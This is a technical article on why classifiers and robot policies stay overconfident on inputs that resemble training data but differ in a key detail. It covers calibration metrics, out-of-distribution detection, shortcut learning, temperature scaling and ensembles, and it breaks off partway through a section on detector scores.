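# Overconfidence of learned policies and classifiers on inputs that look familiar but have changed

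## What does it mean for confidence to be right on an input that is almost familiar?

A machine-learning system is overconfident when it overestimates the probability that its answers or actions are right. This can happen when an input resembles the system's training data but differs in a detail that matters, such as a well-known puzzle with one condition reversed or a kitchen where somebody has moved the bowl. The system responds as it would to the original, often with as much confidence as the original warranted. Researchers have documented such errors in image classifiers, language models and robots. Psychologists have found a similar error in skilled people, who sometimes carry out a habitual action when the situation calls for a different one.

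One instruction in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot manipulation tasks, is to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and place it in a basket. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed the bottle from the scene but kept the instruction. The robot still reached for the spot where the bottle usually stands and tried to grasp the missing bottle.

To call a robot overconfident, we need a confidence number and a definition of what makes that number right or wrong. Reaching for an absent bottle isn't enough, because the robot could do so with a confidence of 0.95 or 0.3, and only the higher figure would mislead someone watching the number.

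### From raw scores to a confidence

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. The robot in the example runs a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a learned policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to motor commands. A classifier maps an input, such as a photograph, to one of $K$ fixed classes.

Inside a neural-network classifier the photograph first becomes a list of numbers, its features, which researchers usually read off just before the network's final layer. The final layer converts the features into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \ldots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

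$$\hat p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck into probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The classifier picks the class with the highest probability, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) follows the usual practice of using that probability as the confidence. Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes and leaves none for "none of these", so with $K$ classes the confidence cannot fall below $1/K$. A two-class classifier's confidence is always at least 0.5, even on a group of inputs where it is right one time in five.

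The natural definition of a robot's confidence is the probability that its attempt at the task will succeed.

### Calibration

Confidence is calibrated if, among all the cases that receive confidence $c$, a fraction $c$ come out right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \in [0,1]$$

Guo and colleagues illustrate calibration with a hundred predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which eighty should be correct. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) applies the same condition to robots, with task success in place of a correct label.

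The condition applies to groups of inputs. The classifier gets a single photograph right or wrong, and neither outcome can refute a confidence of 0.8. The probability in the formula is also defined over a particular distribution of inputs and answers, and the same classifier may meet the condition on one distribution and miss it badly on another. So we can't say whether 0.9 is right for an almost familiar input until we specify which other inputs belong with it. It may be exactly right among inputs like the training data but far too high among other altered inputs.

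Nobody can check the condition at every value of $c$, because confidence varies continuously and test sets are finite. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions by confidence into $M$ bins $B_1, \ldots, B_M$ of equal width, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

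Zero is perfect. A stricter relative, the maximum calibration error, reports the widest gap in any bin.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, which Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, write as

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\,(\hat p_{i,c} - y_{i,c})^2$$

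where $y_{i,c}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. When the only number at hand is a confidence $\hat p_i$ that an attempt will succeed, the usual version is the mean of $(\hat p_i - o_i)^2$, with $o_i = 1$ for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also rewards a system for giving different confidences to cases that end differently, which turns out to be a separate virtue.

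### Ranking failures and flagging the unfamiliar

A classifier that is right on 90% of a test set and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated on that set, but nobody can tell from its confidence which answers are wrong. Another classifier might give 0.55 to every correct answer and 0.50 to every wrong one. It is poorly calibrated, yet rejecting answers with confidence below 0.52 would remove every error. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that calibration and ranking, which means giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, are independent requirements. A hospital that wants to send the least certain fifth of its scans to a doctor needs only the ranking.

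A score's discrimination is how well it ranks one kind of case above another, regardless of its absolute values. The standard measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Halving every confidence would ruin calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged.

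An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data, and much research tries to detect such inputs, often using the same confidence score. The AUROC formula stays the same, but the positives are now unfamiliar inputs instead of the classifier's errors. These two groups overlap only in part, because a classifier can misread an ordinary photograph and correctly read an unusual one. Jaeger and colleagues object that the standard tests of OOD detectors reward a detector for accepting familiar inputs even when the classifier gets them wrong.

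Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that low confidence measures doubt about which known label fits, not doubt about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. In their example, a classifier for cats and dogs assigns high confidence to a picture of an airplane if the airplane happens to have the features that separate cats from dogs.

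Work on OOD detection also reports the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, but papers differ on which inputs count as positive. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, treat OOD inputs as positive, so the false-positive rate is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags by mistake when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes benchmarks that treat familiar inputs as positive, which makes it the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. The choice changes the false-positive rate but not the AUROC, provided that one also reverses the score.

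In practice, too, a method can improve on one of these questions without improving on the others. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets and found none that consistently beat plain softmax confidence at catching the classifier's own errors, although several had been advertised for better calibration or OOD detection. Researchers disagree about whether calibration methods harm the ranking. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) cites an earlier claim that most of them do, because they push the confidences of right and wrong answers closer together, but argues that proper techniques can help on certain tasks. Some recent designs handle the questions separately. *VLAConf* (2026), a confidence method for robots, scores how closely the policy's internal features resemble those of successful demonstrations. A separate step,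 which learns from recorded outcomes, then converts that score into a probability of success.

### Ways of being near

Test inputs can differ from the training data through semantic shift or covariate shift. Under semantic shift, they belong to classes that were absent from training, as when a system that never learned bicycles encounters one. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so that $P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x)$, but the rule from input to answer, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. An example is a system that learned its categories by day and is then used at night. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes.

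Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data and far-OOD inputs plainly do not. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier of apes and bears, for which a meerkat is near and a house number is far. The names make the boundary sound more principled than it is. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, Zhang and colleagues draw it by content, counting pictures of other objects as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet's thousand classes make such judgements hard, so there they draw it by how poorly existing detectors perform. Detectors therefore score low on ImageNet's near sets partly because those sets were chosen for being hard to detect.

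"Near" also covers situations that call for different responses. The meerkat is a new class that resembles a known one. None of the classifier's available answers is right, so it should abstain. A blurred photograph of a dog is a degraded input, but the right answer is still "dog", and the classifier should keep giving it, perhaps with less confidence. The table without its bottle is an altered familiar input, which looks like a known case but differs in a detail that changes the right answer or action. The system may well be capable of the right response, but that response differs from the one that goes with the familiar appearance.

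Altered familiar inputs don't fit neatly into the standard categories. If a photograph is altered so that its right label is a different *known* class, there is no semantic shift, because no new class is involved. It formally counts as covariate shift, since the rule mapping the full input to the right label hasn't changed. But researchers commonly describe covariate shift as "label-preserving", and here the alteration changes the right label. Zhang and colleagues' formal definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) doesn't resolve this either. Under their definition, a distribution is OOD when nearly all its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has almost none. Read literally, that would include the altered photograph, and also a blurred photograph of a dog if no training image was blurred. Yet Zhang and colleagues count the blurred dog as in-distribution because its label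 is a known one.

Most detection benchmarks test new classes. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) describes the usual method as training on one dataset and taking OOD inputs from a second dataset that shares no class with it. Jaeger and colleagues complained in 2022 that research on OOD detection tested nothing else. Some benchmarks have since added degraded inputs, but as familiar inputs that a detector should accept. Detectors often reject them. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that detectors rely heavily on covariate shift, so they can flag a degraded image of a well-known class.

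Altered familiar inputs are probably the hardest to detect. The image is as sharp and well lit as before and may contain no strange object, so a detector that relies on appearance has little evidence to use. The network may not even represent the detail that changed. Li and colleagues argue that training gives a classifier no incentive to learn features that do not help separate its training classes. The same reasoning applies to a robot that saw the bottle in its place in every demonstration, because checking for the bottle would never have improved its imitation. This ranking of difficulty is an inference from how such systems learn, and benchmarks made of new classes cannot confirm it.

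### A gap of 70 points inside an average of 6

A summary statistic can hide a model's overconfidence on altered inputs. In an invented example, a model predicts with confidence 0.9 on each of 1,000 familiar inputs and gets 900 right. It predicts with the same confidence on 100 altered inputs but gets only 20 right. The Brier scores below use only the model's confidence in its predicted class.

| Inputs | Number | Confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Brier score |
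|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1,000 | 0.90 | 900 | 90.0% | 0 points | 0.09 |
| Altered | 100 | 0.90 | 20 | 20.0% | 70 points | 0.65 |
| All | 1,100 | 0.90 | 920 | 83.6% | 6.4 points | 0.14 |

The ECE is 0.064, which looks like mild overconfidence. On the altered inputs, the model would have scored better by reporting 0.5 every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The maximum calibration error doesn't show this. It is also 0.064 because the altered inputs share a bin with the familiar ones. The average gap is 70 points multiplied by the share of altered inputs, so a test set with 10 of them instead of 100 would show a gap of 0.7 points, which few people would investigate. Since every confidence is the same, the AUROC is 0.5 for detecting either failures or altered inputs.

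If confidence on the altered inputs drops slightly, to 0.85, the three questions have different answers. The AUROC for telling altered inputs from familiar ones rises to 1, and a threshold at 0.87 flags every altered input and no familiar ones. The AUROC for ranking successes above failures rises only to 0.71, because 100 of the 180 failures are ordinary errors on familiar inputs, where confidence is still 0.9. The calibration gap on the altered inputs falls only from 70 points to 65. Reporting only the perfect AUROC would be accurate, but it would omit that the model's stated confidence on those inputs is more than four times its accuracy.

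Correcting the average confidence also doesn't correct it for each group. If every confidence in the original example is lowered to 0.836, the ECE falls to zero, but confidence is then 6.4 points too low on the familiar inputs and still 63.6 points too high on the altered ones. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) noticed the same loophole in fairness. A lender can assign every member of a community the community's average chance of repaying a loan, which is perfectly calibrated for the community as a whole but puts its creditworthy members at a disadvantage.

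Their remedy, multicalibration, requires approximate calibration within every group in a specified family, such as all the groups that a small decision tree can pick out from the data. If that family included the altered inputs, a multicalibrated model could not have a gap of 70 points on them. But *Clustered Calibration* (2025) points out that multicalibration can miss groups left out of the family. The guarantees of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also cover only groups that make up at least some minimum share of the population, and their algorithm learns from labelled examples. If the data contain no scene with the bottle missing, the algorithm cannot learn that 0.9 is the wrong number for it.

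## Why do networks give altered inputs high confidence, and does recalibration cure it?

A standard network has no separate way of setting its confidence on altered inputs. It processes the original photograph and the altered one with the same weights, which were trained on examples that never included the alteration. Several parts of the usual training setup raise confidence, but most raise it on every input, and only one explains why an altered input can receive as much confidence as the original.

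### Softmax and cross-entropy

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The earlier logits of 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck gave "cat" a probability of 0.936, and logits of −96, −99 and −100 give the same result. If a logit measures the evidence for a class, values near −100 mean almost no evidence for any class, yet "cat" still gets most of the probability. This can produce high confidence on a picture of a bicycle, which belongs to none of the three classes. But softmax doesn't force high confidence, since equal logits would give each class a probability of one third. It also can't be the main problem when an alteration turns one known class into another, because the right answer is then among the options.

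Training adds an upward push of its own. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log \hat p_y$ for an example whose true class is $y$. With two classes, and $m$ for the margin by which the right logit exceeds the wrong one, the loss is

$$\log(1 + e^{-m})$$

A margin of 2 gives a confidence of 0.881 and a loss of 0.127, a margin of 4 gives 0.982 and 0.018, and a margin of 8 gives 0.9997 and 0.0003. Doubling the weights and offsets of the final layer doubles every margin without changing any answer, and it lowers the loss on every example the network gets right. That loss never reaches zero, so scaling up the logits always lowers it further.

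Guo and colleagues saw the effect in a 110-layer network they trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Late in training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its predicted probabilities for the same images got worse, as measured by cross-entropy. In their comparisons, calibration was also worse in deeper and wider networks and in those with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), although they don't claim that these choices caused the miscalibration.

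With some training methods, increasing the margin indefinitely no longer lowers the loss. Label smoothing lowers the right class's target probability slightly below 1. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.05, the target is 0.955 for the right class and 0.005 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest at a margin of about 5.3 and rises beyond that. Entropy regularisation has a similar effect because it penalises concentrating the probability on few classes.

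Inflated logits explain why a wrong answer has a confidence of 0.99 rather than 0.8, but not why the altered input gets the same logits as the original.

### A feature that carries no weight

Consider a classifier with two classes, A and B, and two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its logit for A is

$$z = 4 \cdot x_1 + 0 \cdot x_2$$

and its logit for B is always 0, so its probability for A is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $x_1 = 1$ that probability is 0.982, whether $x_2$ is 1, −1 or 50. If $x_2$ happens to be the detail that matters, the classifier's confidence cannot react to it.

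Training can leave $x_2$ with no weight when the two features always agree in the training data. Suppose both are 1 for class A and −1 for class B. Then many pairs of weights fit the data equally well, and their predictions differ only on inputs where the features disagree.

| Weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Familiar input (1, 1) | Altered input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | A, confidence 0.982 | A, confidence 0.982 |
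| 2 and 2 | A, confidence 0.982 | undecided, 0.5 each |
| 0 and 4 | A, confidence 0.982 | B, confidence 0.982 |

All three classifiers have the same loss on every training example and on every test example from the same distribution. If $x_2$ really defines the classes, the classifier in the top row is wrong on every altered input, with a confidence of 0.982, and we could not have detected this from its training or its test score. The problem is even clearer with the salad-dressing bottle, because its presence never varied in the demonstrations.

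The solution a real network learns, among those that fit its training data, depends on its architecture and on how it learns. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a "shortcut" as a decision rule that works on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from elsewhere. In the paper's toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A person would go by shape, but location would also work, as would counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The fully connected network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, could not have learned that shortcut.

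Geirhos and colleagues collect similar failures from larger systems. Classifiers trained on images that show cows mostly on grass fail to recognise a cow on a beach. A network may label a green hillside without any animals as a "herd of grazing sheep". They don't expect larger datasets alone to fix this, because a large dataset can contain the same coincidences as a small one. Most of their evidence is wrong answers rather than measured confidence, but the two-feature example shows why those answers could come with high confidence. The logit depends only on the shortcut feature, which is present at full strength.

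### Excessive invariance

A classifier's output is invariant to a change in the input if the change doesn't affect it. Classifiers need some invariance, since a dog remains a dog in poor light. But in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that the output can stay the same even when the image appears to show something else. They built an image classifier whose final layer of numbers determines the input image exactly, so it can be run backwards. On ImageNet, the classification uses only 1,000 of these numbers, the logits. The researchers combined the logits of one photograph with the unused numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the photograph that supplied the unused numbers, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities, and therefore the same confidence, as the photograph that supplied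 the logits.

An approximate version of the attack worked on a standard 152-layer network, so the problem isn't limited to reversible designs. Because the images are artificial, however, they show only that a picture's content can change completely while the logits stay fixed, not how often an ordinary alteration leaves the logits unchanged.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the cross-entropy loss. They write $z_s$ for the logits, $z_n$ for the unused numbers, and $I(y; \cdot)$ for the information that something carries about the label $y$. Since the network loses nothing of the image $x$,

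$$I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n \mid z_s)$$

Cross-entropy training raises the first term on the right. Once the logits suffice to predict the training labels, moving more clues from $z_n$ into $z_s$ brings no further gain, even if those clues would be needed later. A second classifier trained only on the unused numbers, $z_n$, did better than the original one, so they did contain such clues.

Jacobsen and colleagues also planted shortcuts in training images of handwritten digits. In one test, they added to each image a single pixel whose position indicated the digit. A standard network made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of test images without the pixel. In another test, the background texture indicated the digit during training, but the test images paired digits and textures at random. The error rate was 87.8%. A classifier using only texture would get about 90%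 wrong, so this network had learned very little about the shapes of digits. The test with mismatched textures resembles an altered familiar input because it keeps the cue the network relies on and changes the digit that determines the label. For these tests, they report error rates but not confidences.

They proposed a different loss, which penalises the network if the unused numbers still carry information about the label. In the single-pixel test it cut the error of their reversible network from 57.1% to 34.7%. That supports their diagnosis, though about a third of the answers were still wrong. A more popular remedy is to train classifiers to keep their answer when an adversary makes tiny changes to the pixels, but this can backfire if some small changes alter the true label. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that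 classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to changes that alter the true label but not the classifier's answer.

In the two-feature classifier, the final layer gives $x_2$ no weight, but $x_2$ is still a feature that another program could read. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) deals with feature collapse, in which a network maps different inputs to nearly the same features. The change can then be lost before the final layer, so that no score computed from those features can recover it.

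### What the ReLU theorem covers

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a result about overconfidence at the opposite extreme, on inputs far from all training data. It applies to networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The proof starts from the known fact that each such network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and that within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $z = Vx + a$.

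Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by an ever larger number $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight line, crosses a finite number of borders, and then stays in one region for good. In that region the difference between the logits of classes $k$ and $j$ is

$$z_k - z_j = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ that belongs to class $k$. The difference grows in proportion to $\alpha$ unless $(v_k - v_j)\cdot x$ happens to be zero. So one class pulls ahead of all the others without limit, and its probability obeys

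$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \hat p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

The theorem holds for almost every $x$, as long as no region has two classes with identical rows in $V$. Hein and colleagues argue that a normally trained network will hardly ever violate this condition.

The two-feature classifier's confidence rises as the theorem predicts, from 0.982 at $x_1 = 1$ to 0.9997 at $x_1 = 2$, and keeps rising as $x_1$ grows. The word "almost" in the theorem allows for the direction in which only $x_2$ grows, where the logit stays at zero and the confidence at 0.5.

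None of this explains overconfidence on inputs close to the training data. The theorem needs $\alpha$ to be large, but pixel values have an upper limit, so, as Hein and colleagues point out, it doesn't directly apply to images. A table without its bottle is also close to the training scenes, so the network doesn't have to extrapolate. Confidence is too high in these cases because the logits don't change when an important detail does, rather than because they keep growing with the input, as they do far from the data.

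Remedies for distant inputs may therefore have no effect on near ones. Hein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalises confidence on images of smoothed noise, and confidence fell both on noise and on pictures from unrelated datasets. They also proved that a radial basis function network's confidence falls towards $1/K$ far from the training examples, because its logits are sums of terms that fade with distance. But a small step away from a training example hardly changes those terms, so such a network could be as confident on an altered familiar input as on the original.

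### Temperature scaling

The standard correction leaves the network as it is and rescales its logits. Guo and colleagues call it temperature scaling. One runs the finished network on labelled examples that it did not train on and stores the logits. One then searches for the single number $T$, the temperature, that gives these examples the lowest cross-entropy when it divides all their logits. From then on the system reports the confidence

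$$\hat q = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. At $T = 2$, logits of 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability falls from 0.936 to 0.736. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the network's predictions stay the same. On a 110-layer network for CIFAR-100, adjusting the temperature alone reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

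Guo and colleagues assume that the examples used for fitting and those met later come from the same distribution, and the argument for the method fails without this assumption. Suppose that the two-feature classifier is right on 90% of its familiar inputs, where it always gives a confidence of 0.982. Fitting then gives $T = 1.82$, which lowers the logit from 4 to about 2.2 and the confidence to 0.9, matching the accuracy on familiar inputs. An altered input still has a logit of 4, so it also gets a confidence of 0.9, even if the classifier is right on only a fifth of such inputs. Any formula that uses only the logits has the same limitation, because it must give equal logits equal confidence.

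Even when the logits do change, $T$ may not suit other inputs, because it reflects the network's average overconfidence on familiar examples.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is usually a set of networks, perhaps five or ten, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. It averages the probabilities the networks give each class for a new input and takes the largest average as its confidence. Confidence stays high when the networks agree and drops when they disagree.

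The three classifiers in the table above would work well as an ensemble. On the familiar input (1, 1), each gives A a probability of 0.982, so the ensemble does too. On the altered input (1, −1), their probabilities for A are 0.982, 0.5 and 0.018, so the ensemble's confidence drops to 0.5, even though no member saw such an input in training.

This works only because the members rely on different features. Three copies of the classifier with weights 4 and 0 would all output 0.982 and do no better than one. Different random starting weights may not produce enough variety, because members with the same architecture and data may well learn the same shortcut.

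### Calibration under shift, from 2019 to 2026

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of these methods under shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained residual networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They then applied 16 types of distortion, such as blur, to the test images at five strengths, making 80 shifted versions of each test set. The table gives the median ECE across these versions and the 75th percentile, above which lies the worst quarter.

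| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on undamaged and slightly damaged images. It still helped at the 75th percentile but left most of the error. Ensembles held up better, and five networks were enough for most of the gain. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under medium and strong shift, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone.

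On other kinds of data, temperature scaling could worsen calibration. Ovadia and colleagues tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements by randomly replacing some of the category codes in its inputs, and temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. They also trained a small recurrent network to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics and gave it posts on ten other topics. Only ensembles consistently spread their probabilities more widely on the new topics, and temperature scaling made no marked difference. In a test with bacterial DNA, classifiers trained on 10 classes of bacteria received inputs from those classes mixed with inputs from 60 new ones. Even with the best method, an ensemble, fewer than 65% of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

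The image results concern damaged pictures whose right label stays the same, so they say nothing direct about altered familiar inputs.

Image classifiers have improved since. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, with three older ones on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. The recent networks were underconfident on familiar images. ConvNeXt got 86.2% right with an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer got 81.8% right with an ECE of 0.038. On ImageNet-V2, a set of newly collected photographs, the recent networks' ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while the older networks' ECE rose by between 0.016 and 0.051.

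ECE can fall under shift even as a network becomes more confident relative to its accuracy. Suppose that a network is right on 86% of familiar images with an average confidence of 77%, and that a shift lowers its accuracy to 75% and its confidence to 72%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 3 only because the network started out underconfident and its accuracy fell more than its confidence. Hekler and colleagues interpret their results similarly: shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in all the networks, and in the recent ones this partly cancelled the initial underconfidence. They also found that this drift was much smaller in the recent networks, so part of the improvement is real.

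Recalibration can remove the safety margin that underconfidence provides. An underconfident network needs a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence on every input. For ConvNeXt, temperature scaling cut the ECE on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016. For EVA, it raised the ECE on the most heavily damaged images, by 0.018 at the fourth of five damage levels and by 0.034 at the fifth.

*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) reports the same danger in chest X-rays. The study fitted temperatures for lung-condition classifiers on CheXpert, the X-ray collection they were trained on, then tested the classifiers on another collection, MIMIC-CXR. All the fitted temperatures were below 1, between 0.746 and 0.820. At $T = 0.746$, a logit of 2 gives a confidence of 0.936 instead of 0.881, whether the answer is right or wrong. On MIMIC-CXR, the scaling had a mixed effect on ECE but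 systematically raised the confidence of wrong answers, which a hospital that checked only ECE could miss.

The broadest recent test of natural shifts is *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025). Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, from wildlife photographs to mammograms, and tested them on images from other places, scanners or populations. Classifiers that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, were substantially better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work that found a similar benefit from larger models and larger pretraining datasets. Roschewitz and colleagues credit the pretraining, because model size didn't account for the gain in their tests.

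They also improved temperature scaling simply by adding photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the images used for fitting, about one for every ten. This improved calibration under shift across the datasets, even for medical scans, and plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data. The textures probably work by lowering the fitted confidence, since no confident answer about them is warranted. But a single temperature also lowers confidence on familiar inputs, and calibration on familiar images got worse on several datasets. Label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation similarly gave the lowest uncorrected ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets, but often worsened calibration on familiar data.

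*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) treats good calibration on familiar data and low confidence on unfamiliar data as conflicting objectives. It proposes letting the system abstain on inputs where it expects calibration to be poor, which requires some way to recognize those inputs.

Ensembles of three classifiers remained among the most effective methods in the tests by Roschewitz and colleagues. Calibrating each member before averaging gave a lower ECE on shifted images, while calibrating the average afterwards was often better on familiar ones. A likely reason is that averaging lowers confidence wherever members disagree. An ensemble of calibrated members is therefore likely to be slightly too cautious on familiar images, but this caution helps on shifted ones. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models.

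Pretrained models still need a correction fitted to the new conditions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested foundation models for satellite images under simulated cloud. At the third level of cloud, applying a temperature fitted on clear images barely changed one model's ECE, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles helped somewhat but left large errors. These recent studies all use images, so text classifiers may not have improved to the same degree.

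### Distance-aware networks

Another approach is to make confidence depend on how far an input lies from the training data. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* does this in two steps. The first is to restrict the part of the network that computes the features, $f$, so that distances between inputs neither vanish nor explode:

$$c_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \;\le\; c_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

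The lower bound prevents feature collapse, and the upper bound keeps the features smooth enough to generalise. The second step adds a Gaussian process on top of the features, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows as an input's features move away from those of the training examples. The method can then estimate uncertainty by running one network once, whereas an ensemble has to run several.

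Both steps matter. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues put a Gaussian process on top of an ordinary network, and it did no better than other last-layer methods, which did worse than plain softmax on shifted images. Feature collapse would explain this, but they did not test for it. Results with newer networks are more encouraging. In *Beyond Accuracy*, adding a Gaussian process on top of a satellite-image model roughly halved the model's overconfidence under heavy cloud, with comparable accuracy.

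Heavy cloud, however, changes most of the picture. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* also highlights a test with a large change, in which a classifier of animals and vehicles has to detect pictures of house numbers. An altered familiar input is, by definition, close to a training example, and the lower bound guarantees only that a small change in the input changes the features by at least some small amount. Gaussian processes commonly measure similarity as $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between two sets of features and $\ell$ sets the scale. At a distance of $3\ell$ the similarity is 0.01, and the model becomes uncertain. At $0.1\ell$ it is 0.995, and the confidence barely changes. The bound also depends only on the size of the input change, so a missing bottle need not move the features any further than a shadow that alters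 the pixels by the same amount.

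## How do detectors of unfamiliar inputs work?

An OOD detector adds a separate test of whether an input resembles the training data, whereas recalibration, ensembles and distance-aware networks try to correct the confidence itself. If the input doesn't resemble the training data, the system can abstain or hand the case to a person. Most detectors work on an already trained classifier, and they differ mainly in which of its internal numbers they use.

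### A score and a threshold

A detector computes a single number $S(x)$ for each input, usually higher for more familiar inputs, and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ if } S(x) \ge \lambda, \quad \text{flag } x \text{ if } S(x) < \lambda$$

Some scores run the other way, so that a high value means unfamiliar, and the comparison is then reversed.

Researchers set the threshold $\lambda$ by running the detector on familiar inputs held back from training and choosing a value that most of them, typically 95%, score above. With 10,000 such images, $\lambda$ lies near the 500th lowest score. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) count it as an advantage that this step needs no information about unfamiliar data. The step controls the rate of false alarms, but it doesn't show how many unfamiliar inputs the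 detector will catch.

A false-alarm rate of 5% can also be too high when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar. If the detector flags all 100, along with 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs, about five out of six alarms are false.

### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, $\max_k \hat p_k$. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that this score can detect unfamiliar inputs even when it is misleading as a measure of confidence. Their classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but its confidence on real digits was generally even higher, so the AUROC was still 0.90. The score was much worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs that resembled the training data. For a part-of-speech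 tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on blogs, whose style is closer to newspaper text. The tagger's average confidence on the blogs was 93%.

Softmax can also make a familiar image look unfamiliar. If the logits are 8, 8 and 0 for two similar dog breeds and a truck, the top probability is only about 0.5, although the picture clearly shows a dog. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) noticed this problem on datasets with many similar classes and proposed using the highest logit, $\max_k z_k$, instead. Here it is 8, and it would be the same if only one breed fit.

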